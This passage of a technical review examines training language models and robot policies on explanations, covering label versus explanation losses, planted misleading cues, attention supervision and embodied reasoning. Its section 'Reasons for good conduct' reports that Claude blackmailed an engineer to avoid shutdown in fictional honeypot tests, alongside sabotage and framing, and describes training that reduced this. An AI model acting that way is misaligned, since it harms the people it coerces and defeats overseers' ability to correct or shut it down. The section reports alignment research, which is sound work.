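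The averaging may not explain the whole difference between the two methods. Separately averaged training also puts each example's label and explanation in the same batch (the group of examples used for one weight update), whereas mixed training draws them at random. Shi and colleagues did not test the pairing and the averaging separately.

Giving the label a small share of the average loss does not always cause harm either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, placeholders took up as many tokens as real explanations but did not lower accuracy. A model soon learns to predict placeholders perfectly, after which they no longer affect its weights. An explanation is never fully predictable, so the model keeps adjusting its weights to predict the wording better. Label accuracy suffers only if these adjustments compete with learning the label.

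Further evidence from explain-before training comes from a different research group. In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) first trained models on explanations and answers together. In a second stage, the models still received the explanations, but only the answer tokens counted towards the loss. For four models with three to eight billion parameters, this stage raised the average score by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The score gives 70 per cent weight to accuracy and 30 per cent to whether the output has the right format. The second stage was added to the ordinary training, so some of the gain may be due to training for longer.

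### Smaller gains for larger models

The advantage of separately averaged training over label-only training shrinks as the models grow.

| Model | Gain in accuracy | Share of label-only errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.6 points | 14% |
| 1.8B | 2.9 points | 15% |
| 7B | 0.3 points | 3% |
| 32B | 0.4 points | 5% |

Larger models gain less from explanations partly because they make fewer mistakes to begin with. But the share of errors removed also falls sharply between 1.8B and 7B, so that is not the only reason. On Chinese linguistics, the 7B model still got 23 per cent of its answers wrong after label-only training, and adding explanations lowered that by only a quarter of a percentage point. Perhaps larger models already have most of the knowledge that the explanations contain, as Hase and Bansal suspected of pretrained models in general.

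The gains at 7B are also so small that they may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues trained the 7B model twice with equal weights, once for the main comparison and once for the test of coefficients. On the stance task, the two results were 94.51 and 94.05 per cent, and label-only training fell between them at 94.41. Shi and colleagues did not publish the variation between seeds.

For the smaller models, the gains depended strongly on the task. The 1.8B model improved by 8.6 points on commonsense reading comprehension, where label-only training reached 69 per cent, but by only 0.3 points on the topics task, where label-only training reached 93 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also found that tasks with low label-only accuracy gain most. The models here answered directly, so extra computation at inference cannot explain the gains.

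### Tasks absent from training

Explanations made a larger difference on tasks the models had not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained each model on 10 of the 11 task types and tested it on the remaining one, again with direct answers. The training with explanations used separate averages.

| Test task | 0.5B, labels only | 0.5B, with explanations | 1.8B, labels only | 1.8B, with explanations | 7B, labels only | 7B, with explanations |
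|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2% | 39.4% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Stance | 44.5% | 51.0% | 67.8% | 74.3% | 87.0% | 89.4% |
| Linguistics | 26.9% | 41.1% | 43.5% | 47.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6% | 44.2% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

The average gain was 8.1 points at 0.5B, 4.2 at 1.8B and 1.1 at 7B. When the models had trained on these four tasks, the gains were 4.4, 3.6 and 0.3 points. A plausible reason is that labels teach a model how to match inputs to answers in one task, while explanations also contain ways of reading a text that are useful in other tasks.

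Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences at 7B are uncertain. Some of the larger gains may come mostly from following unfamiliar instructions more reliably, rather than from better understanding. Before this training, the 0.5B model scored only 7.7 per cent on linguistics, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form.

Shi and colleagues emphasise that the 7B model trained on explanations did better on two of these tasks than a 72B model that had not been fine-tuned. The 7B model needed explanations to pass the larger model on only one of them, stance, where they raised its score from 87.0 to 89.4 per cent, compared with the larger model's 89.2. On reading comprehension, label-only training had already taken the 7B model past the larger model's 80.0 per cent.

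### Short explanations after the label

Explain-after training lowered accuracy in every comparison by Shi and colleagues, but it had clearly raised accuracy for Wadhwa and colleagues. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) also report a positive result in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a model with 400 million parameters to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe. A larger model had written one sentence about each training example, and the small model learned to write this sentence after its verdict.

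Alderete and colleagues trained the model with low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that change while the original weights stay fixed. They also replaced the explanations with other texts. Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on safe requests and its accuracy on unsafe requests.

| Text after the verdict in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% |
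| Explanation of a different request | 80.3% |
| Explanation of a different request with the same label | 81.1% |
| Explanation of this request | 82.7% |

Training on the right explanations added 4.0 points, while training on a fixed sentence of the same length added nothing. As with the placeholders, the model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which it had almost no further effect. Training on explanations of other requests still gave 42 to 60 per cent of the gain, which is surprising because both Caruana and Mu et al. had found no benefit from mismatched targets. Here the mismatched explanations were still on the right subject, so the model may have learned something about unsafe requests in general, or the unpredictable text may have acted as regularisation.

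The 4.0-point gain is probably an overestimate. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate, the model trained without explanations improved by 1.7 points. They did not retrain the model with explanations at that rate, so the true advantage might be closer to two points. When they trained all the weights instead of adapters, explanations added only 1.3 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero.

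Shi and colleagues also used adapters, so adapters cannot explain why explain-after training failed for them, but the length of their explanations may. Alderete and colleagues' explanations had about 34 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues' had 36. Shi and colleagues' explanations went through the text step by step and were several times longer, so the label made up a much smaller share of the loss. Consistent with this, Wadhwa and colleagues' students did slightly better with 15 key tokens than with full explanations. But the tasks and models also differed, and none of these studies compared short and long explanations with everything else held constant.

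### Where the two large studies disagree

Zhu and colleagues agree with Shi and colleagues that writing an explanation first lowers accuracy on many tasks that mainly require understanding a text. They seem to disagree about difficult tasks. Zhu and colleagues found the largest gains on these, but in Shi and colleagues' collection, explain-before training lowered the 7B model's accuracy on reading comprehension with common sense from 89.5 to 68.3 per cent. That task includes logic puzzles and had the longest explanations of the five tasks.

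The two measures of difficulty disagree on this task. It should have gained if difficulty is judged by the length of its explanations, but its label-only accuracy marks it as easy, and the formula of Zhu and colleagues predicts a loss of about 4.5 points. The actual loss was more than four times as large. If a model can learn to get the answer directly, a long explanation mainly adds opportunities for mistakes. Arithmetic is different because the model needs the intermediate results, and Shi and colleagues included no arithmetic.

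Differences in how answers were sampled may explain some of the remaining gap. Zhu and colleagues chose each answer by a vote over ten attempts, which can cancel out occasional bad explanations. Shi and colleagues used a single attempt, choosing whichever of two sampling settings gave better results.

Zhu and colleagues did not average the training losses separately or test whether models trained on explanations could answer directly. Under those conditions, some of their 11 drops in accuracy might become small gains, as happened for Shi and colleagues. The gains of more than 40 points in arithmetic would probably shrink, because the model would again have to do the whole calculation before writing its first word.

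## Tests with misleading cues and unfamiliar situations

A model that relies on a misleading cue can do well on an ordinary test set, because the cue usually predicts the label there too. If explanations teach a model to use better features, they should help more on tests where the cue fails. Two earlier results suggest this. When several features fitted the rewards, simulated agents followed whichever one their explanations named, and Shi and colleagues' language models gained more from explanations on kinds of task absent from training.

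### Planting a cue

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, tested the idea by planting misleading cues in training data. For one task, deciding whether a social media post is offensive, they selected 500 offensive posts that mention a username with an @ sign and 500 harmless posts that do not. The rule "a post is offensive if it contains @" is correct for every post in this training set, so adding more labeled posts chosen the same way would not show that the rule fails elsewhere.

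The test posts come from the original data, where the @ sign has no such link with the label. One is "@AnonymousCookie I can't wait to see the new planet of the apes." GPT-3 labeled this post offensive after label-only training, but after training with explanations, it generated an explanation that the post did not imply anything offensive and labeled it correctly.

Training on the explanations can make a model rely less on the cue, because the @ sign is of little use for predicting them. For example, the explanation for a post claiming that women shouldn't be sports announcers was that the post "implies that women are not competent". A model has to use the meaning of the post to predict this.

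To measure the damage from a cue, researchers train the model once on ordinary data and once on data with the planted cue, then test both versions on the same cases:

fall = accuracy after ordinary training − accuracy after training with the cue

They do this with and without explanations and compare the two falls.

### Recent tests with other kinds of explanation

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran similar tests on several ways of training on reasons. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) introduces a method that did better than label-only training on three datasets with strong misleading cues, whatever the size of the training set. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses pictures of clothes on unrelated backgrounds, with a planted cue that matches the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of cases. Its explanations are outlines of the object rather than sentences.

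Training of this kind can also strengthen a misleading cue. *GridVQA-X* (2026) adjusted the loss for locating the relevant objects in an image and the weight of the label loss, producing one model that used the spatial relations in the image and another that relied on misleading statistical patterns planted in the data.

Poor explanations can themselves introduce false associations. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that teacher models sometimes write explanations that do not support the answer or add nothing to it, which leads small students to link questions directly with answers. They train the student to answer from correct explanations and revise incorrect ones. The method worked on familiar and unfamiliar reasoning datasets.

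The most detailed comparisons for explanations written as sentences date from 2022 and 2023 and used much weaker models than today's.

### Four tasks with planted cues

Ludan and colleagues used explain-before training with 1,000 examples per task. The tasks were to judge whether a post is offensive (SBIC), choose the more sensible of two sentences (ComVE), judge whether a claim is true (CREAK) and decide whether one sentence implies another (e-SNLI).

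They planted four cues in each task, one at a time: a long input, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in a group of inputs that another language model represents similarly. People would find the last cue hard to notice. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). Because of rounding, some falls in accuracy differ by 0.1 from the difference between the other columns.

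| Task | Ordinary data, labels only | Ordinary data, explanations | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, explanations | Fall, labels only | Fall, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% | 11.2 | 4.7 |

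Accuracy fell less with explanations on all four tasks, but it ended higher on only three. The clear gains were 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI. On SBIC, the fall was 6.5 points smaller, but the model trained with explanations had started four points lower, so it ended only 2.5 points ahead. On ComVE, it ended slightly behind.

The fall in accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness, as the results for T5-base, a much smaller model, show. With explanations, it scored 49.8 per cent on ComVE after ordinary training and 50.1 per cent after training with a cue. Its accuracy didn't fall because it was guessing in both cases. With labels alone, its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 62.1 per cent, but it was still clearly more accurate than with explanations.

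Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the model's answers and the cue. On e-SNLI, explanations lowered it from 0.49 to 0.18. On ComVE, it was only 0.14 without explanations, so there was little to reduce.

Explanations hardly helped against the length cue on SBIC, raising accuracy from 50.4 to 53.4 per cent, perhaps because harmless posts get a stock explanation such as "this does not imply anything offensive". A model can use the length of a post to choose between the stock phrase and an accusation, just as it can use length to choose the label.

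### Strong cues and large models

The planted cues were unrealistically strong, so Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue on e-SNLI. Explanations lowered accuracy by 2.4 points when the cue was unrelated to the label and raised it by 18.6 points when the cue matched the label perfectly. They began to help at a correlation of about 0.8. If both labels are equally common and the cue is equally reliable for each, a cue with that correlation matches the label in 90 per cent of cases.

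A perfect cue was more harmful when there was more training data. In a follow-up on ComVE and SBIC with the tense and length cues, label-only training was one point ahead of training with explanations on average with 1,000 examples, but 8.4 points behind with 4,000.

Ludan and colleagues repeated the main experiment with smaller models. These are averages over the four tasks and four cues:

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary data, labels only | Ordinary data, explanations | Planted cue, labels only | Planted cue, explanations |
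|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 0.22 billion | 71.9% | 53.0% | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 79.1% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 79.7% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 83.2% | 76.8% | 58.7% | 63.8% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 86.4% | 81.3% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 88.0% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 81.4% |

With ordinary data, explanations lowered every model's average accuracy, though by less than two points for the largest. When the data contained a planted cue, explanations lowered accuracy for the smallest model in the table and clearly raised it for the three largest. Curie gained more than Davinci, probably because the cues misled Davinci less even without explanations.

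Ludan and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations mattered by swapping them between examples with the same label. On CREAK and e-SNLI, with three of the cues, the original explanations raised accuracy by 10.3 points on average and the swapped ones by 2.9. The researchers suggest that even irrelevant text may distract a model from the cue.

Explanations written by GPT-3 itself worked almost as well as those written by people. Given ten human examples and the correct labels, GPT-3 wrote the rest of the training explanations. These raised accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

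As in other explain-before experiments, the gains may come from better features or from the explanation that the model writes in the test.

### Cues that were already in the data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used naturally occurring cues and explain-after training. Each training example appeared twice, once with only the label and once with the label followed by an explanation.

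They trained more than 700 models with 140 to 774 million parameters on two tasks, SNLI, with the explanations from e-SNLI, and CommonsenseQA. The cues in SNLI include words that hint at contradiction, such as "nobody", as well as the word "outside" and high word overlap, which both tend to go with entailment. CommonsenseQA has far fewer such cues.

Several test sets for SNLI contain cases where the cues fail. The table shows the results for BART-large after training on 1,000 pairs, averaged over five seeds.

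| Test pairs | Labels only | Effect of explanations | Effect of shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| People edited them to change the label | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| A classifier that sees only the second sentence gets them wrong | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Cues point to the wrong label | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Shared words suggest entailment wrongly | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

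The gains on the middle three tests are slightly larger than on ordinary pairs, as expected if explanations reduce the use of cues. The last row provides little evidence because the model was close to guessing.

The benefit did not last as the training set grew. Ross and colleagues used up to 100,000 pairs, and with the larger sets, explanations made most models worse on some tests of this kind. BART-large was the main exception. For T5, explanations lowered accuracy on the shared-word test at every training set size. Within a model family, larger models generally gained more or lost less.

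On CommonsenseQA, the effect depended on what the explanation was about. For a question about where to get a dog if you do not have one, a positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. A negative explanation covers the other options, for example that dogs found outside are street dogs. With 1,000 questions, positive explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, negative ones lowered it by 4.1, and combining the two lowered it by 2.3.

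Negative explanations are about twice as long as positive ones, but cutting them to the maximum length of the positive ones did not remove the loss. Ross and colleagues suggest that text closer to the right answer may be a better target. For GPT2-medium, however, the combined explanations worked slightly better than the positive ones.

### Why the two studies disagree

For small models, the findings of Ludan and colleagues and Ross and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ludan and colleagues also found that explanations nearly always lowered the accuracy of T5-base and BART-base. Their strong results come from models many times larger than any that Ross and colleagues trained.

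The order of label and explanation matters too. Both studies trained BART-base on 1,000 e-SNLI examples without a planted cue. Explanations lowered accuracy by 39 points when the model wrote them before the label, but raised it by 0.2 points when the model wrote them after. The comparison is inexact because Ludan and colleagues reduced the task to two labels and Ross and colleagues added a label-only copy of each example. Even so, a small model can evidently lose far more accuracy when it has to write its explanation first than when it can stop at the label.

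Natural cues are also weaker than planted ones. A word such as "nobody" is absent from most SNLI pairs, and the pairs that contain it are not always contradictions. Explanations helped Ludan and colleagues' largest model only when the cue was strong, so their results give little reason to expect explanations to help with ordinary SNLI.

This difference may also explain why more data had opposite effects. When the cue is perfect, every additional label supports it, so explanations become more valuable. When it is imperfect, a larger dataset contains more exceptions, and a model can learn from these without explanations. Predicting the explanation text may then hurt performance more than it helps.

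The results for shuffled explanations may conflict simply because the two studies shuffled them differently. Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations only between examples with the same label, so each explanation still broadly fitted the answer. Ross and colleagues mention no such restriction. If they shuffled across labels, many of their models' target explanations contradicted the answer.

It remains unclear whether large models resist planted cues because of their weights or because they write an explanation during the test. Training a large model on data with planted cues, with the label placed before the explanation, would settle this.

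### Steering attention instead of writing

Explanations can also guide a model that never learns to write them. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) used the e-SNLI explanations to influence which words BERT attends to.

A Transformer combines information from different words through attention. Each attention head assigns every word a weight that determines how much the word contributes, and the weights add up to 1. BERT's classifier predicts the label from a special position at the start of the input, so Stacey and colleagues trained the attention from that position.

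Take the pair "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog is sleeping in his bed". The explanation for the contradiction is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Apart from common function words, it shares "dog" and "swims" with the first sentence and "dog" and "sleeping" with the second. Each of these four words gets a target weight of 0.25, and all others get zero. The loss is

L = L_task + (λ/H) · sum over heads and words of (actual weight − target weight)²

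where H is the number of heads trained in this way. Suppose one head puts 0.1 on each of the four words and 0.6 on a full stop. Its penalty is 4 × 0.15² + 0.6² = 0.45, and most of it comes from the full stop. BERT did in fact pay a lot of attention to punctuation before this training.

With λ at 1, training three of the 12 heads in the last layer worked best. The table gives average accuracy over 25 seeds after training on the full SNLI dataset.

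| Test | Labels only | With attention training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77% | 90.17% |
| SNLI pairs that a classifier gets wrong from the second sentence alone | 79.36% | 80.15% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as its training set | 72.28% | 73.19% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 72.52% | 73.36% |
| Pairs with misleading shared words | 56.83% | 58.42% |
| ANLI | 31.81% | 31.41% |

The gains on SNLI and MultiNLI are small but statistically significant. The gain on pairs with shared words is less certain because it was no longer significant after Stacey and colleagues corrected for testing several datasets. When they shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI fell below that of label-only training, so the gains depended on marking the right words.

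The same e-SNLI explanations had brought no clear gain when Camburu and colleagues trained models to predict their text. Attention training directly changes the features the classifier uses to predict the label, and the model doesn't have to learn how to word an explanation. It also counters the tendency of SNLI models to underuse the first sentence. When Stacey and colleagues trained all 12 heads, the share of attention on the first sentence and the marker after it rose from 23 to 51 per cent.

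However, attention training discards much of the explanation. It marks "sleeping" and "swims" as important without conveying that nobody can do both at once, and it cannot use facts that appear in the explanation but not in the input. It also helped a stronger model, DeBERTa, less, raising its accuracy on SNLI only from 92.59 to 92.69 per cent.

### Reasons for good conduct

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its language model Claude, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in tests with fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios can stop this, but the model may learn only how to behave in those scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to include the reasons for good conduct in the training text.

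Tests called honeypots give the model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. The unethical acts include blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, chose the unethical way in 22 per cent of cases on average.

The researchers first trained the model directly on test-like cases. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faces a similar temptation and kept only those in which it resisted. For another dataset, they added instructions to the prompt, such as to weigh the role of AI carefully and to act openly. The responses then contained more discussion of ethics and values. They removed the instructions before training and again kept only the responses that resisted the temptation.

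In a third dataset, a user faces the dilemma, for example because breaking a norm would help them reach a reasonable goal. The AI only has to give thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A model reviewed and rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of that document.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in honeypots |
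|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | close to zero |
| Advice to users, responses not rewritten | – | 19% |

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent comes closest to separating the effect of the reasons from that of the behaviour, because both datasets use the same kind of cases and the AI resists the temptation in both. The number of examples does not seem to explain the difference, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

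The added instructions may have improved the conduct shown in the responses as well as the arguments, though. The most effective version also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. With the instructions, the AI was more likely to recognise and reject the temptation, which some responses written without them ignored. A stricter control would keep each action but remove its justification or replace it with one from another case.

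The advice data do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the situation changes as well. The rewriting step does not isolate it either, because rewriting could improve a response in many ways at once.

The reasons in these training sets are part of the response the model is trained to give and have no separate loss, so they are not explanation targets in the strict sense. In the advice data, explaining is the main task. The test-like transcripts are closer to explain-before training, since the AI discusses its obligations before deciding what to do. The model can do the same in the test. In one published example, a model trained on the advice data goes through five options before accepting its shutdown. The improvement could therefore depend partly on the reasoning the model writes during the test. Kutasov and colleagues did not use hidden reasoning in these training sets, so "reasoning"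 here means the explanation a user can read.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories describe the characters' motives as well as their actions. With a large dataset of this kind, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories mattered and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

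Separate audits tested whether the improvements carried over to other situations. Training directly on test-like cases lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in the audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audits, despite having the smallest dataset. The large test-like dataset apparently included the ethical reasoning too, so training on reasons alone may not make good conduct carry over, and the kind of situation in the training data seems to matter as well.

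Anthropic has used these methods in all its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, but they have not solved the wider problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

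## Robot policies trained on written reasoning

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a language model that can already process images and train it to imitate recorded robot movements.

Some developers add written reasoning to these recordings. The table shows one moment of a simulated kitchen task from the training data of *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026). Positions run from 0 to 1,000 across and down the camera image.

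| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it |
| Plan | Approach the stove knob, grasp it, turn it, release it, grasp the moka pot, place it on the stove |
| Current subtask | Approach the stove knob |
| Reason for the subtask | The gripper is still open above the counter and nothing has been done yet, so the arm has to come down to the knob |
| Movement | Move left 4 cm, keep gripper open |
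| Object positions | Moka pot from (395, 527) to (688, 789), stove from (94, 418) to (395, 754), and a frying pan |
| Gripper position | (508, 234), then ten future points leading left to (453, 234) |
| Action | Numbers for the next ten small changes in the arm's position, its rotation and the gripper |

Only one row contains a reason. The others describe the scene, divide up the task or summarise the movement, so most of this text is not an explanation in the strict sense. Robotics researchers call all of it reasoning, or embodied chain-of-thought.

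Robots make it easy to test whether written reasoning improves behaviour, because researchers can score the action directly. They can check whether the pot ended up on the stove, regardless of how well the policy described the kitchen. The weak point is the quality of the text, since machines produce nearly all of it. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), the simulator supplied the positions and movements for the simulated tasks, while two AI models wrote the plans and reasons.

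### Three hypotheses and how to separate them

Policies that write such reasoning before every action generalise better than plain VLAs, but they are slow. On the same graphics card, a plain VLA can choose three to four actions a second, while one that writes its reasoning first takes two or three seconds per action. Chen and colleagues asked why reasoning helps, and whether a robot could get the benefit without writing anything.

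Researchers have considered three hypotheses for why training on written reasoning helps robot policies. Predicting the reasoning may give the policy better representations. Reasoning may also act as a curriculum, because a policy can first learn to turn an instruction like "move left" into an action, which is easy, and later learn the harder step of turning an image into an action. Or the additional tokens may simply give the network more computation before it acts.

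In the full method, the policy writes its reasoning and then its action. Each of the following training recipes keeps only part of this method, and none requires the robot to write reasoning when deployed.

| Recipe | What happens in training | Hypothesis it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Co-training | Half of each batch maps images to reasoning, the other half maps images to actions | Representations |
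| Pre-training | The policy learns to write reasoning first and then trains only on actions | Representations |
| Explanation dropout | The policy writes reasoning and then an action, but a random number of the reasoning parts is missing | Representations |
| Scaffolding | As in explanation dropout, except that the policy only reads the reasoning and has no loss for predicting it | Curriculum |
| "Thinking" tokens | A row of 50 to 350 full stops takes the place of the reasoning | Computation |

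Co-training is the same thing as separate-output training. Explanation dropout is explain-before training in which some examples have no reasoning, so the policy also learns to act directly from the image.

### Results on 90 simulated tasks

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with one billion parameters on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl in it. They tested it on the standard tasks, on versions with objects in unfamiliar starting positions, and on versions that also contained irrelevant objects. They ran 13,500 trials of each policy.

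| Training | Success on the standard tasks | Gain over the plain policy, all three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 82.0% | – |
| "Thinking" tokens | 79.4% | −3.8 |
| Co-training | 84.2% | +1.9 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1% | +2.9 |
| Pre-training on reasoning | 87.1% | +5.4 |
| Explanation dropout | 89.4% | +9.0 |
| Full reasoning, written before every action | 90.8% | +9.2 |

The policy trained with explanation dropout achieved almost all of the gain from full reasoning without writing out any reasoning at test time. Having it write out its reasoning then made little difference.

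Explanation dropout scored 6.1 points higher than scaffolding, which differs only in that the policy doesn't have to predict the reasoning. It also scored 7.1 points higher than co-training, in which the policy predicts the reasoning but never uses it to choose actions during training. Policies therefore gained little from either predicting the reasoning or using it to choose actions, but a lot from doing both.

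The full stops lowered success, which counts against the idea that more computation is all that matters. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, full stops are not equivalent to written reasoning. A policy that writes "the carrot is on the left" can use this result in everything that follows, whereas a full stop doesn't record anything the network has worked out.

Pre-training on reasoning also made training longer, adding 100,000 steps to the 200,000 that the other policies had. The extra steps probably do not explain its gain, because some policies did about as well after 100,000 steps as after 200,000. The published margins of error, about 0.4 points, reflect only the number of trials and not the variation between seeds, so the gains of two or three points are less certain than they look.

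### Why co-training did so little

The small gain from co-training is surprising, because it is the recipe closest to the method of Hsieh and colleagues, which improved accuracy on all four of their language datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy learned reasoning and actions with largely separate parameters. At the start of training, the policy has no good features for either, so it fits a crude mapping from images to actions while it is still learning to reason. By the time reasoning has produced better features, the policy already predicts actions without them. Pre-training avoids this because the whole network has learned to reason before it sees any actions.

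Learning theory cannot predict such a separation, and Chen and colleagues did not look inside the networks for it. They think a larger, more varied collection of reasoning might force the two tasks to share more.

The reasoning may also have outweighed the actions in the loss, as long explanations outweighed labels in the work of Shi and colleagues, since an action in this policy takes up only seven tokens. But this cannot be the main reason, because explanation dropout has a similar imbalance and still gained nine points.

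### On a real robot the order changes

Chen and colleagues then tested four policies on a real robot arm. This time the policies had seven billion parameters and were trained on Bridge, a much more varied set of recordings. The tasks included unfamiliar objects and unusually high targets. Each policy had about 111 trials.

| Policy | All tasks | Target placed high up | Watermelon onto a towel | Reach for ketchup, wrench or mallet |
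|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50.5% | 8.3% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Explanation dropout | 60.4% | 25.0% | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Pre-training on reasoning | 69.4% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Full reasoning | 77.5% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Full reasoning was now clearly ahead of explanation dropout, and pre-training had moved into second place. Each policy's standard error is between 4 and 5 points, so the 9-point gap between pre-training and dropout could be due to chance, as could dropout's advantage over the plain policy.

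For the dropout policy, Chen and colleagues took an existing reasoning policy and switched its reasoning off. This was possible because many of its training examples happened to lack reasoning, but nobody had chosen that proportion as a dropout rate. The 17-point difference between the first and third policies with reasoning in the table is therefore good evidence about switching reasoning off in this particular policy, but weaker evidence about how well explanation dropout can work on real robots.

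When the robot did not write out its reasoning, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90 is so narrow that a policy can memorise the reasoning, whereas varied scenes require it to locate the objects each time.

### Acting with and without the written reasoning

A more recent experiment by Lu, You and colleagues (2026), *TacitVLA*, casts doubt on that account. They point out that earlier comparisons changed the training data mixture or the way the policy produced actions as well as the reasoning. They therefore trained pairs of policies on identical sequences, with only one difference between the two.

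The policies have two parts. A language model processes the images and writes the reasoning, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns the language model's internal features into movements. In one policy, the action expert can attend to the reasoning, so the robot has to wait for the language model to write it. In another, TacitVLA, a mask hides the reasoning from the action expert during both training and use. The language models in these two policies learn to write the same text. A third policy trains without reasoning.

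Lu and colleagues ran this comparison on four benchmarks, three with robot arms and one with self-driving cars. On all four, TacitVLA matched the policy that generated its reasoning before acting, and it chose its movements up to 3.4 times as fast. Its success rate was up to 17.1 percentage points higher than that of the policy trained without reasoning. The driving policy was trained on 3.8 million recorded events.

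Two of the benchmarks require the robot to remember things such as how many times it has pressed a button. On these, TacitVLA keeps a written list of the subtasks it has attempted, adding each new entry while the arm is moving. The policy without reasoning has no such list, so the gains on these benchmarks reflect the combined effect of the list and the training signal.

TacitVLA is similar to separate-output training, but it succeeded where co-training had gained little, possibly because its language model also learns to predict a coarse version of the action after the reasoning. The robot never uses this prediction, but learning it ties the reasoning to the action inside the features that the action expert reads, much as explanation dropout does.

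*R³* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its robots generalised better when they wrote out their reasoning during use than when reasoning served only as a training signal. However, these robots use a language model that writes reasoning to steer a separate controller whose weights stay frozen. Training on reasoning cannot improve the controller's own features, so it can help only through the language model's instructions. Writing out the reasoning may therefore matter more for such a robot than for one in which the same training shapes both reasoning and movement.

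### Movement text helps more than goals and plans

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* also tests which parts of the text are useful. It assembles what it calls the largest collection of robot recordings with written reasoning, totaling 978,743 recordings and 2,592.5 hours. About nine tenths of the individual samples come from AgiBot World.

To test the effect of the text's content, they trained a four-billion-parameter model to write one or more kinds of text and then output an action. They evaluated it on VLABench, a difficult set of simulated tasks. The plain policy succeeded in 19.0 per cent of cases, or 25.2 per cent after earlier training on the Bridge recordings. The table gives the change from these baselines in percentage points.

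| Text | No earlier training | Earlier training on Bridge | Bridge, with explanation dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Current subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object positions | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
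| Movement and reasoning | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
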